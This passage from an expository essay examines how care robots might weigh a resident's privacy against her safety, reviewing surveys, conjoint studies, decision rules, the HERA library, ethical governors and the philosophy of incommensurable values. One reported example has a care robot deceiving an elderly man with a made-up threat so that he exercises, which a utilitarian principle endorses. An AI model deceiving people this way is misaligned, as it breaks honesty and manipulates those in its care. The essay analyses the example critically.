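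Vanderelst and Willems concluded that surveys can provide rules for a robot. But they had been looking for rules that nearly everyone accepts, and 75% agreement leaves up to a quarter of people with a rule they reject. Adjusting for each person's own ranking of how invasive the actions are did not bring their answers closer together, as it should have if people disagreed only about invasiveness. Respondents probably also gave privacy and Annie's health different weights, so they would accept different amounts of invasion for the same health benefit.

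The setting affects people's judgements too. Landuyt showed 20 people, including care workers, managers and engineers, videos of a robot moving among people under two steering programs. Participants from hospitals preferred the program that kept to its lane and stopped when someone was in the way, because it was predictable. Participants from elderly care thought stopping and waiting seemed inattentive, and preferred the program that moved aside. In an emergency, nearly everyone preferred the program that moved aside.

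Twenty people spread over several jobs and institutions is a small sample, and steering is very different from privacy. The thesis also contradicts itself, recommending wider safety margins for care homes in one passage and for hospitals in another. Still, it gives designers a reason not to assume that weights from a hospital will suit a care home.

### Choices that state the price

In a conjoint study, people choose between whole systems, such as one that detects emergencies quickly but stores data permanently and another that deletes the data but only gives reminders. Researchers estimate a utility for each feature from many such choices. These utilities are closer to what a robot's designer needs, because participants can't ask for perfect safety and perfect privacy at once.

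*Nothing Else Matters!* (2019), a German study of home monitoring, had 140 participants imagine that they were caring for a relative and choose among four packages ten times. The participants' average age was 35, more than half were still in education, and only 18.6% had ever looked after a family member who needed care. Each package specified who could see the data, how long the system kept it, what kind of safety it offered, and how it made the carer's life easier. Access to the data accounted for 27.5% of the decision, safety and storage for 24.7% each, and relief for the carer for 23.1%.

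These percentages are swings, so they depend on the range of levels included for each attribute. The researchers divided the participants into two groups according to their choices. In one group, the "care novices", utilities for safety ran from +42.5 for fast help in an emergency to −65.5 for a mere feeling of safety, so safety accounts for 27% of their decision. If the researchers had left out the mere feeling of safety and the other utilities had stayed the same, the figure would have been 17%, even though no one cared less about safety.

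The article probably puts three of the novices' percentages under the wrong headings. It gives safety as 13.5% of their decision and storage as 27.0%, but the utilities it prints imply 27.0% for safety, 25.8% for storage and 13.5% for relief, the same three numbers that appear in the text. The article also says that safety mattered more to the participants with more experience of care (19.2%) than to the novices, but the utilities imply the reverse.

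Even with the corrected numbers, we cannot work out from the study how many minutes of faster rescue would make up for a camera in the bathroom, because its safety levels differ in kind rather than amount. A study that offered rescue after ten minutes, an hour or two hours, along with different sensors, could estimate c and H on the same scale, and the designer could then divide one by the other.

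Schomakers and Ziefle came closer in a conjoint study of emergency detectors with 274 participants. The detector's reliability mattered most, followed by the risk of falling, and privacy mattered less than either. That fits the break-even formula, in which the probability of an emergency counts as much as the values do. They also found that people considered some features unacceptable whatever the system offered in return, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

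Older people themselves gave a similar answer in a survey of 1,296 Dutch older adults. According to *The Influence of Privacy on the Acceptance of Technologies for Assisted Living*, their worries about privacy were secondary to the expected benefits of living safely and independently. But this ranking doesn't establish how much weight privacy should get. With the weights from the swing exercise, privacy is secondary at either 10 points or 2, yet the robot behaves quite differently at each.

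### Whose weights count

In Kim and colleagues' study, care workers and medical staff disagreed about filming, and the robot's settings followed the care workers' views. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, lists conflicts between such groups among the unresolved questions.

The simplest answer is to use the resident's weights, because it is her body and her bathroom, but an accident also affects other people. When Louis was ill in bed after his long wait on the floor, his daughters-in-law took turns staying with him for several days. Draper and Sorell argue that relatives' interests should have some influence on how the robot is set up. Their participants agreed only where those interests concerned the care itself. They did not think that protecting an inheritance entitled the family to stop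 Louis from gambling.

A utility model can preserve that distinction if each person supplies numbers only for their own losses. Suppose Louis sets c at 1 and H at 200. His daughters-in-law's interests are taken into account by letting them add 50 to H for the trouble that a long wait causes them, which lowers the break-even probability from 0.5% to 0.4%. If they could also replace his judgement of what his privacy is worth with their own, and set c at 0.1, the probability would fall to 0.04%.

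Paid carers have a different kind of influence because they can withdraw. In Draper and Sorell's study, they were generally less willing than relatives to let the older person make the final decision. One carer said that if Louis refused alerts, carers could no longer help him stay at home. That may be a fair condition, but if he agrees to alerts because of it, the designer learns only that he prefers being monitored to moving out, not how much he minds being monitored.

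A manufacturer might try to avoid the problem by averaging everyone's weights. Suppose ten residents all have an H of 200, and nine put the cost of being seen at 1 while the tenth puts it at 21. The average is 3, which gives a break-even probability of 1.5%. With the long-tailed curve, the robot goes in after about 31 minutes, five minutes later than nine of the residents would want and eleven minutes earlier than the tenth would. Using the median, 1, would give the nine the timing they want, but the tenth resident's weight would have no effect on the decision.

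Averages can also hide disagreement. In *Nothing Else Matters!*, letting only the emergency services see the data had a utility of −9.6 for the whole sample, which suggests mild dislike, but the utility was +49.0 for novices and −102.8 for the more experienced group. The experienced group preferred to share data with relatives and people they trusted, while the novices rejected relatives and favoured professionals. Draper and Sorell's participants mostly sided with the novices, accepting that health workers would see the data but worrying about families seeing it. Because people disagree about this, a robot that calls someone before opening the bathroom door has no safe default contact.

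The two German groups differed only when they had to choose. On ordinary rating questions, they gave nearly identical answers about the system's benefits and drawbacks and about whether they would use it.

A robot rarely needs average weights. It can usually identify whose bathroom it is outside and use that person's weights. It needs default weights only until someone has asked the resident about their preferences, and for actions that affect several people at once.

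### When the resident has dementia

The focus groups thought that declining mental abilities could be a reason to give a person's choices less weight, especially when safety was at risk. But they were discussing a robot for people without such decline, so their view is weak evidence for designing a dementia care robot.

Dementia affects several parts of the model, which should be kept separate. In Fleming and Brayne's study, people with severe cognitive impairment waited much longer on the floor, so the estimate of danger should rise. The robot will then check sooner without any change to the weights. A designer who also reduces the weight on privacy because of the dementia may be counting the same danger twice. The diagnosis does not show that the resident minds being seen any less, and she may mind more if she no longer understands what the machine in her bathroom is.

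Dementia does affect how well a resident can tell anyone her weights. A swing-weighting interview requires her to imagine several outcomes and compare them, and she may lose the ability to do this while she can still say clearly that she wants the robot to leave. One solution is to ask early. Some of Draper and Sorell's participants resolved the conflicts in the stories by assuming that the person had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived, and a resident could similarly record her weights in advance.

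The weights are harder to settle when she later objects to what she agreed to. Her earlier answer was better informed about the risks, and keeping to it respects a decision she made when she was able to. But she made that decision without knowing what living with the robot would be like, and keeping to it now means frightening her. A reasonable compromise is to use the recorded weights for the trade-off and count her present distress as a harm of going in. The robot would then go in less readily if she screams whenever it appears, but would still check on her when the danger is high.

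Relatives can help by describing what used to embarrass her or how she reacted to carers in the past. The designer needs to ask about this separately from how much privacy the relatives think she should have.

### Negotiation inside the robot

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to handle conflicting preferences. The robot works in public places such as shopping malls. For example, it is guiding Alice and her small child to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to the pharmacy, and it has to decide whom to help first.

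Every user has a profile that ranks considerations from 1 to 5. Alice gives 4 to people with a small child, 3 to people in a hurry and 2 to elderly people. Bob gives them 5, 3 and 4. The robot then plays both sides of a negotiation. It makes an offer on behalf of one user, revealing one fact about them at a time, and scores it using the other user's ranks:

1. Bob interrupted, so he goes first. The robot offers that he is elderly. In Alice's profile that scores 2, and her own situation (a child and a hurry) scores 4 + 3 = 7, so the robot rejects the offer on her behalf.
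2. The robot makes a counter-offer for Alice, that she has a small child. In Bob's profile that scores 5, and his own situation scores 4, so the robot accepts on his behalf and carries on helping Alice.

If neither side accepts before the facts run out, the robot uses a default rule such as first come, first served. Legal requirements and emergencies override the negotiation. The robot does not tell either user about the other, and it deletes their data once it no longer needs it.

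Reichert and colleagues tested the system in simulation with ten invented users. These users form 45 pairs, and either person in a pair can interrupt, which makes 90 cases. The researchers worked out the expected result of each case by hand, and the robot matched all 90. It gave the same answer whichever user interrupted. Decisions took between about 1 and 1.6 seconds, even with 100 considerations to rank, and most of that time was spent starting the software.

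The perfect score shows that the program follows its own rules. The expected answers came from the same profiles and no real people took part, so the test could not show whether people would think the results fair.

The scoring is also questionable. Each fact is either true or false, so a mild allergy counts as much as chest pain. And the robot adds up ranks as if they were amounts. Alice gives her highest rank, 5, to people with health conditions, and 3 each to people in a hurry and people who are anxious in crowds. Someone who is both in a hurry and anxious in crowds scores 6 in her profile, and would go ahead of someone who only has a health condition.

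The framework would suit a care ward where one resident has been in the bathroom longer than expected and another calls for the robot. It is less suited to the original dilemma, because the privacy and safety at stake belong to the same resident, who has nobody to negotiate with. A designer could create a second party by giving her daughter a profile. The robot would then treat mother and daughter as equals in a negotiation about the mother's body, and somebody would have to decide beforehand whether the daughter should have an equal say.

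## Rules for combining the two values

The robot needs a rule for turning privacy and safety scores into a choice. Nearly every calculation so far has added the scores. Addition is easy to check, but it can exclude a reasonable compromise no matter how the resident weights the two values.

### Three options at the bathroom door

Suppose the robot can stay out, listen at the door, or enter with its camera on. The designer scores each option from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) for privacy and for safety, and the safety score already accounts for the probability of an emergency. The numbers are again invented.

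| Option | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Listen at the door | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Enter with the camera on | 0.10 | 0.95 |

A robot at the door can hear a fall or a cry, but it also hears the resident using the toilet, and it misses silent emergencies. None of the three options dominates another, because switching between any two improves either privacy or safety and worsens the other.

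The choice depends on the rule:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with more than about 45% of the weight on privacy | Stay out |
| Weighted sum, with less than about 45% on privacy | Enter |
| Constraint: safety of at least 0.5, then most privacy | Listen |
| Product of the two scores | Listen |
| Lexical priority, safety first | Enter |
| Lexical priority, privacy first | Stay out |

### Why no weight makes listening win

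Let w be the weight on privacy and 1 − w the weight on safety. The totals are:

- Staying out: 0.2 + 0.8w
- Listening: 0.55
- Entering: 0.95 − 0.85w

Staying out scores higher than listening when the weight w is above 0.4375, and entering scores higher than listening when w is below 0.4706. These ranges cover every possible weight, so listening is never the best option. It comes closest when w is about 0.4545, where the other two options tie at 0.564.

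As a designer adjusts the weights, the robot will therefore switch directly from leaving the resident alone to filming her. Interviewing her more carefully about how she weighs privacy against safety would not change this.

The reason is visible on a graph with privacy on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. On the straight line from staying out to entering, safety is 0.575 where privacy is 0.55. Listening scores 0.55 on both, so it falls just below the line. If its safety score were 0.6, it would be above the line and would be the best choice for privacy weights between about 44% and 47%. Knocking did well in the earlier calculation because the robot learned so much from the answer that knocking ended up far above the equivalent line.

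This is a general result for decisions with several objectives. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a weighted sum always picks an undominated option if all the weights are positive. But changing the weights can reach every undominated option only if the available scores form a convex set, which roughly means that the outer edge has no dents. No weights can reach an option inside a dent, a point that *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits to Koski (1985) and to Das and Dennis (1997). The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend towards extreme solutions and are risky to use when the shape of the edge is unknown. With three options, the designer can check the shape by drawing one line before asking anyone for weights.

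### Whether the weighted sum is making a mistake

Suppose the robot tossed a coin to decide between staying out and entering with its camera on. Its average scores would be 0.55 for privacy, the same as for listening, and 0.575 for safety, slightly higher than for listening. If the scores are true utilities, so that only their averages matter, the weighted sum correctly rules out listening.

Most people would still dislike a robot that decides by coin toss whether to film a resident. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) excludes random plans partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. The resident might also object to the average itself if she thinks being filmed on half her visits is much worse than being overheard on all of them.

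In that case the scores are wrong, and the designer should correct them before changing the rule. Raising the privacy score for listening from 0.55 to 0.59 is enough to put listening above the line. But if the resident accepts the scores and still prefers the middle option, she cares about avoiding a very bad result on either value, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

### What the other rules require

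A constraint needs a cut-off, and the robot's choice can depend heavily on where the designer sets it. If the minimum safety score is 0.2 or less, the robot stays out of the bathroom. If the minimum is above 0.2 but no more than 0.55, the robot listens, and if it is higher, the robot enters. Raising the minimum from 0.55 to 0.56 therefore brings a camera into the bathroom, although no one could measure a difference that small in safety.

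Above 0.95 no option qualifies, so the designer has to specify what the robot does then. In the care-home proposal *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) have the robot explain the conflict and look for another way to give the person what they want. That works when a resident asks for cigarettes, but not when someone is unconscious on the floor and cannot discuss alternatives.

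Multiplying the scores favours balanced options, because a score near zero on either value brings the product close to zero. Listening scores 0.3025, staying out 0.2 and entering 0.095. A designer can give the values different weights by raising each score to a power. If the powers add up to 1, listening scores highest whenever the power on privacy is between about 0.24 and 0.63, so the choice doesn't depend on precise weights.

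However, the product depends on where each scale has its zero. Suppose the designer adds 0.3 to all three safety scores so that the scale can allow for worse outcomes. Staying out now scores 0.5 and listening 0.4675, so the robot stays out. The same change would not affect the ranking under a weighted sum. A designer who uses the product therefore has to defend the choice of zero as well as the weights.

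Engineers also use the weighted Chebyshev rule for dented edges. It finds each option's largest weighted shortfall from the ideal and picks the option where this is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of 1 on both values, the largest shortfall is 0.45 for listening, 0.8 for staying out and 0.9 for entering. According to *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023), varying the weights in this rule can reach every undominated option in the problems it studies. But as *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) notes, the rule can also pick a dominated option. If a better microphone raised the safety score for listening to 0.6 with no loss of privacy, the largest shortfall would still be 0.45, so the rule would score the two microphones equally.

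Lexical priority needs neither weights nor cut-offs, but the lower-ranked value almost never affects the decision, because two options rarely tie exactly on the higher-ranked one. A safety-first robot would film the resident for an extra 0.001 of safety, however much it reduced the resident's privacy. The designer could treat small differences as ties, but would then need a cut-off for what counts as small.

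### HERA: one description, several principles

Robot programmers often use lexical priority without saying so. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2018) point out in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* that a robot's priorities may just be the order in which a programmer listed its plans in a file.

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) instead describes a software library, HERA, that evaluates the same situation under several ethical principles. The designer lists the possible actions and their consequences as true-or-false variables and writes equations for what causes what. The designer also gives every action and consequence a utility and states which consequences each action is meant to bring about. HERA then reports whether each principle permits each action, and which conditions the action fails.

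The principles include:

- **Utilitarian:** an action is permissible if no alternative has a higher total utility.
- **Pareto:** an action is permissible if no alternative dominates it.
- **Double effect:** an action may do harm as a side effect, but not as a means to something good. The action itself must not be bad, its agent must intend some good and no harm, and the good must outweigh the harm.

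In one example, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes this lie, exercises and becomes healthy. His false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. The utilitarian principle requires the lie, the Pareto principle permits both lying and not lying, and double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is the means of getting him to exercise.

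Lindner and colleagues regard such disagreements as useful, since the robot can hesitate and ask a person. Their prototype, IMMANUEL, explains its verdicts aloud. But a robot outside a bathroom may have nobody to ask, and the Pareto principle would not help it much. The principle permits all three options in the earlier example because none of them is dominated.

Under the principle of double effect, whether the robot may enter can depend on which harm the designer gives a negative utility. Suppose the resident behind the same door has certainly collapsed, and the robot enters with its camera on, sees her, recognises the emergency and calls for help. If the designer assigns the negative utility to "the robot sees her undressed", this harm is the means of rescuing her, so the principle forbids the robot to enter. If the designer assigns it to her later embarrassment instead, the harm is only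 a side effect, and the principle permits entry.

Dennis and Fisher ran into the same problem with a smart home in *Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024). They used Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. During a fire at night, the house could turn on its lights and tell people to evacuate. Getting everyone to safety had a utility of +10, and having the lights on had −1 because it used electricity. People could not leave without light, so the lights, despite their negative utility, were a means to safety, and the house did not tell people to evacuate. Dennis and Fisher could not at first agree on a fix, but now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later consequence of the lights being on.

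The lesson drawn from the smart-home model is that asking people to approve a robot's values is not enough. A resident could agree with every number in the model and still not notice that it would leave her in a burning house.

### Uncertain values in HERA

HERA can also represent a robot's uncertainty about what is good. The robot holds several versions of the model, each with different utilities and a probability, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule when people praise or criticise something.

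Lindner and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately absurd example in which the robot does not know whether baking a cake is good or bad, or whether killing three people is good or bad. This gives four possible versions of the problem, each with an initial probability of 25%. They assume that people are four times as likely to praise a good thing as a bad one, and four times as likely to criticise a bad thing as a good one. After the robot sees someone praise a cake and someone criticise a killing, the version in which cakes are good and deaths are bad has a probability of 64%. The robot then adds up the probabilities of the versions in which a principle permits an action. Under the utilitarian principle, baking is permissible with a probability of 80% and killing with a probability of 20%.

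Under the Pareto principle, killing still has a 36% probability of being permissible. The principle permits it even in the version where cakes and deaths are both bad, because killing three people avoids baking a cake. The probability that an action is permissible also doesn't reflect how bad a mistake would be, so a designer could not safely set a rule such as "act if the probability exceeds 30%".

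A care robot could use the same method to learn how much a resident minds being seen. If it started out undecided and she scolded it for coming in, it would become 80% sure that she minds. But HERA's model cannot represent a 5% chance that she has collapsed, because its causal equations give definite results. Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes to future work. HERA alone therefore cannot compare the break-even probability with the chance that she has collapsed.

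### Governors and what a proof covers

An ethical governor can be added to almost any robot, because another program proposes the actions. A version that Alan Winfield and colleagues built simulates each available action and scores the outcome for each person and for the robot as 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If the people are equally safe whatever the robot does, it may take any safe action. Otherwise it must take the action that is least dangerous for them.

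The idea was tested on small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans walking towards a hole. A rescuer robot could save them by getting in their way. With one stand-in, it succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The design specified a strict priority, but the program that ran on the robots used a weighted sum, with weights that reproduced the priority.

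*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) rewrote the governor as an explicit lexical rule. The rule keeps the actions that do the least harm to humans, and among those, the ones that do the least harm to the robot. The robot then chooses the remaining action that takes it closest to its goal.

They checked the program with a model checker, which explores every possible run instead of a sample. In a simulated world of 5 by 5 squares, they proved that the robot always reached its goal. They also found that one human never fell into the hole, but the other did with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move took it to the far corner, which put the hole between the robot and this second human.

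They also tested the governor by itself, with four abstract actions that could each have any combination of four bad outcomes, for a total of 65,536 cases. It chose an action that put a human in the hole only when all the other actions did so too.

This proof shows that the software follows its ranking, which is useful because much simpler models in the earlier sections had errors. It doesn't show that the ranking is right or that the simulator predicts accurately. In the bathroom, the simulator would have to predict what is happening behind a closed door. If the resident had fallen and the simulator wrongly predicted that she was fine, the governor would not help her, even though it followed its ranking correctly.

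Dennis and colleagues describe their language as too simple for conflicts between privacy and reporting in the home, because it treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. A robot using it also plans only one action ahead, so it may enter a situation where every remaining action is bad.

Dennis and Fisher later wrote that a designer should ask separately whether a program follows its rules and whether those rules are the right ones. For the first question, they describe a governor that ranks actions by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put preventing harm to people first, obeying people second and the robot's own survival third. Model checking confirmed that the governor broke a lower law only when every alternative broke a higher one. At the bathroom door, this governor would follow its rules correctly but ignore the resident's instruction whenever going in reduced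 the expected harm even slightly.

For the second question, they suggest checking scenarios where the right answer is clear, for example that the house always evacuates in a fire. A designer could write similar tests for the bathroom. The robot must get help if it hears a fall and a cry for help, and must stay out if the resident went in a minute ago and has just said she is fine. These tests would catch the double-effect mistake, but they would not settle the difficult cases in between.

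### A medication robot with an adjustable character

The formula for the rule-bending robot's thresholds in the bathroom simulation was missing. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) gives a threshold formula for a related robot, which reminds a resident to take medicine. In the paper's simulation, the resident puts off the reminder, then acknowledges it but does not take the dose. The robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose, or report it to a care worker at once. Its rules require it to obey the resident and to report a dose that the resident acknowledged but did not take.

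The governor scores each action on autonomy and wellbeing, and estimates the risk. Recording the missed dose scores 0.5 on autonomy, and reporting it scores −0.7, the same as disobeying. Each further reminder subtracts another 0.1. Wellbeing scores depend on how important the medicine is and how many doses the resident has missed. As in the bathroom simulation, a knowledge base of past cases then supplies expert advice.

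If the rules and the expert advice agree, the robot follows them. If they conflict, its "character" decides, which now includes an appetite for risk as well as preferences for autonomy and wellbeing. When the advice is to break a rule, the action must pass three tests:

1. On the value that the advice is meant to serve, the action must score above a positive threshold, which is lower if the robot cares more about that value.
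2. On the other value, it must score at least (C − 10) / 10, where C is the robot's preference for that value. A preference of 9 sets a floor of −0.1, and a preference of 3 sets one of −0.7.
3. Its risk must not exceed (e^(R/4.17) − 1) / 10, where R is the appetite for risk. The limit is about 0.03 when R is 1 and about 1 when R is 10.

These rules are constraints, and as with the safety minimum in the three-option example, a small change in a setting can abruptly change the robot's decision. If the bathroom robot used the same formula, its autonomy preference of 3 would set a minimum of −0.7, which is exactly the score for disobeying an instruction. A preference of 4 would raise the minimum to −0.6, and the robot would never go in, however long the resident had been there.

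Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters in six cases. In three cases, involving either an important medicine such as insulin or a moderately important one with two missed doses, all four robots reported the problem equally quickly, because the expert agreed with the rule. The characters made a difference when less was at stake. With a medicine of low importance, such as a painkiller, and two missed doses, the robot that favoured wellbeing told the care worker, while the robot that favoured autonomy and accepted risk recorded the missed dose. The moderate robot kept reminding the resident, because its constraints ruled out both recording, which reduced wellbeing too much for its character, and reporting, which reduced autonomy too much.

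Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Only one of their 48 ratings was below 3, a 2 for the moderate robot's nagging. The average was 4.5 in the three cases where every robot did the same thing, and 3.7 in the three where a robot's character, the new feature, could affect its behaviour.

Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take each robot's character, rules and expert advice into account. A high rating therefore means that the robot behaved as a robot with those settings should, and is only weak evidence about whether anyone should choose those settings. One ethicist gave both autonomy-focused robots a 3 in a case where they followed the expert and reported the resident, because robots with such an extreme character should have overruled the expert.

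Three settings also cannot describe every reasonable preference. Ramanayake and Nallur give the example of a care home that wants its robot to report quickly about a low-importance medicine but be more tolerant about a moderately important one. No character produces both behaviors, because a preference for wellbeing strong enough to trigger a report about the first medicine also triggers one about the second. The care home could edit the stored cases instead, but only within the limits the character allows.

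### Constraints over a whole day

A robot makes many decisions a day, and each one affects the next. Planning methods that account for this often search for the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns the most reward while keeping something undesirable, such as the number of intrusions, within a limit.

The limit usually applies to the expected total, so a mix of extremes can again score better than a compromise. Suppose the designer asks for the most safety with an average privacy score of at least 0.55. A robot that stays out on half of all visits and films on the other half meets that limit and is slightly safer than one that always listens. To rule out filming, the designer has to forbid it on each visit.

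Some methods limit individual actions. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes a "moral shield" that, before the robot chooses, removes any action that conflicts with the robot's obligations. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) suggests using a shield for duties to respect a limit, while the robot learns by trial and error how to fulfil duties to achieve something. Staying out is a duty of the first kind, and getting help to the resident is a duty of the second. These duties can conflict, so the robot also needs a ranking of its reasons.

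In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) write the constraint in a formal logic of obligation and have the robot maximise utility while satisfying that constraint. Their method is guaranteed to reach a local maximum, so no small change to the policy would improve it, but a very different policy might be better.

Training a robot to respect a constraint can also fail in practice. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested learning programs on 98 simulated dilemmas based on the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one. It ranked the moral norms and turned the ranking into weights. With two norms the weights are 200 and 1, so an improvement of 0.01 on the higher norm outweighs any possible improvement on the lower one. A third norm needs a weight of 20,200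 and a fourth about 2 million.

A program that learned from its task reward minus the weighted moral penalty did best in all 14 reported combinations of ranking and scenario. Two other programs learned to maximise the reward while keeping the penalty below a limit, and one of these did worse than random actions in 13 of the 14 combinations. A weighted sum with extreme weights therefore enforced the ranking better than explicit constraints did, at least with these training methods.

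These penalties would need to change for a care robot. For norms such as "do not push", the penalty applies only to the first violation in each run. If a run lasted a day, a robot that had already walked in on the resident once could do so again for the rest of the day without further penalty.

Kolker and colleagues avoid both weights and limits. A constraint can leave a robot with no acceptable plan, so their planner looks for the least objectionable one. It discards dominated plans, then looks for objections that could be raised in hindsight to each remaining plan. An outcome counts against a plan if another plan led to a better outcome and had been expected to. The planner multiplies each objection by the probability of the outcome, adds the results, and picks the plan with the lowest total. People can rank the moral theories behind the objections or treat them as equal.

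The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. The planner found eight undominated plans in about a twentieth of a second. It chose one that put Carla at no risk when her interests were ranked above Hal's, but accepted some risk to her when their interests were ranked equally.

The same formulas work badly at the bathroom door. If safety ranks above privacy, the robot goes in at any probability of a collapse above zero. If they rank equally, it stays out at any probability below 100%, because going in always raises an objection about privacy, while staying out raises one about safety only if the resident has collapsed. If we also assume that a collapsed resident loses no privacy by being found, the robot goes in once the probability passes 50%. It would use the same threshold for a glance through the door as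 for a recording that it keeps for ten years, because the method counts objections without measuring how serious they are.

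## Whether privacy and safety can be put on one scale

A designer can get weights for privacy and safety by questioning a resident, but that does not prove that the weights measure anything. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on building values into AI systems, concludes that such values have no correct weights. If privacy and safety are like this, a longer interview won't make the weights more accurate, because the resident has no true weights to discover.

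People who think of privacy as a right can agree that a late rescue is far worse for the resident than an intrusion, and still deny that this entitles the robot to go in.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. In his example, someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that seems wrong. Ruth Chang named this reasoning the small-improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out its general form.

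Suppose the resident is choosing between two settings for her robot. On the watchful setting, it comes into the bathroom after 20 minutes and keeps the recording for two days. On the discreet setting, it never comes in but phones a carer after an hour.

1. She thinks hard about both and finds neither better than the other.
2. The designer offers an improved watchful setting, which deletes the recording after one day. She prefers this to the original watchful setting.
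3. She still does not find the improved watchful setting better than the discreet one.
4. The two original settings therefore cannot be equally good. If they were, anything better than one of them would be better than the other.

No model that gives each setting a single score can reproduce these judgements. If both original settings score 50 and earlier deletion adds 1, the improved setting scores 51, higher than the discreet one. If earlier deletion adds nothing, the model fails to reproduce her preference in step 2.

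Wang (2025) makes the same point about weighted sums in general in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Using a weighted sum assumes that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Listing the undominated options instead does not solve the problem, because a choice can be easy even when neither option dominates. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates, because only the second includes cake, but nobody would find the choice hard.

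### Why she might be unable to rank them

The resident may not know enough to have a clear preference. If she has never lived with a robot, she can only guess how she would feel about one coming in, and trying each setting for a fortnight might settle the question. But Wang argues that a choice can stay hard even when the facts are clear. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother, would have struggled even if he could have predicted exactly what each choice would achieve.

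Other philosophers, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not settle it. "Better" may have borderline cases too, in which one setting is better than the other or the two are equal, but nothing determines which of these is true.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Her argument that such options are still comparable can be applied to the robot by making the watchful setting worse in small steps, with the robot coming in a minute later each time. Eventually it comes in after five hours, still with its camera on. This is clearly worse than the discreet setting, and therefore comparable with it. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect cannot turn two comparable options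 into incomparable ones. So each earlier version, including the original watchful setting, must also be comparable with the discreet one. Since the original is not better, worse or equally good, the two are on a par.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning relies on the vagueness of "comparable". It resembles the old puzzle that seems to prove a single grain of sand is a heap, starting from the premise that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.

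A small improvement to one option does not settle a choice between two that are on a par, but a large one can. For example, the resident might prefer the discreet setting if the robot phoned after 15 minutes instead of an hour. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that parity is not transitive. The improved watchful setting is on a par with the discreet one, which is on a par with the original watchful one, yet the improved setting is better than the original. If the robot may switch between any settings on a par, it can move from the improved watchful setting to the discreet one, and then to the original watchful one. Each switch seems acceptable, but the resident ends up with a worse setting than she started with.

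Expected utility also faces a problem. Suppose two software updates each install one of the original settings at random, but never the same one. The first update also makes the robot slightly quieter. It seems obvious that she should choose the first. But whichever setting it installs, she gets a slightly quieter version of that setting instead of the other one, and she does not consider that better. The philosopher Caspar Hare argues that she should choose the first update anyway, but philosophers have not reached a consensus.

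### Whether every policy implies a rate

Designers can reply that they cannot avoid using an exchange rate between privacy and safety. A robot that enters whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 0.5% treats one late rescue as equivalent to 200 intrusions, and one that stays out at 50% treats an intrusion as at least half as bad as a late rescue. On this view, leaving the rate unstated only makes it harder for the resident to object to it.

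This reply is right about the robot's behaviour, but it does not show that the values were comparable. Suppose the managers of two care homes cannot decide between thresholds of 0.5% and 2%, and each tosses a coin. The first home's robot gets an implied rate of 200 intrusions to one late rescue and the second home's gets a rate of 50, though neither manager believes in either figure. Economists can infer values from choices if they assume that the chooser had a complete ranking, but, as Wang notes, that assumption already excludes incommensurability, so it cannot be evidence against it.

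Wang, for example, describes planning software for self-driving cars that adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort and progress. Engineers set the weights using test scenarios. The weights imply a rate of exchange between comfort and safety, but nobody claims that this rate is a defensible moral judgement.

Still, designers have a good reason to write the rate down. Suppose a robot checks the bathroom when the probability of an emergency is 0.2%, but checks the bedroom only when it is above 5%, even though intrusions and late rescues are equally bad in both rooms. At those thresholds, the robot makes 500 bathroom checks for each emergency it finds, while 20 extra bedroom checks would find one. Replacing those 500 bathroom checks with 20 bedroom checks would find just as many emergencies with 480 fewer intrusions. Anyone who cares about both privacy and safety should welcome that change,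 even if they think no rate between the two is correct. A designer who never works out the implied rates would probably miss the improvement.

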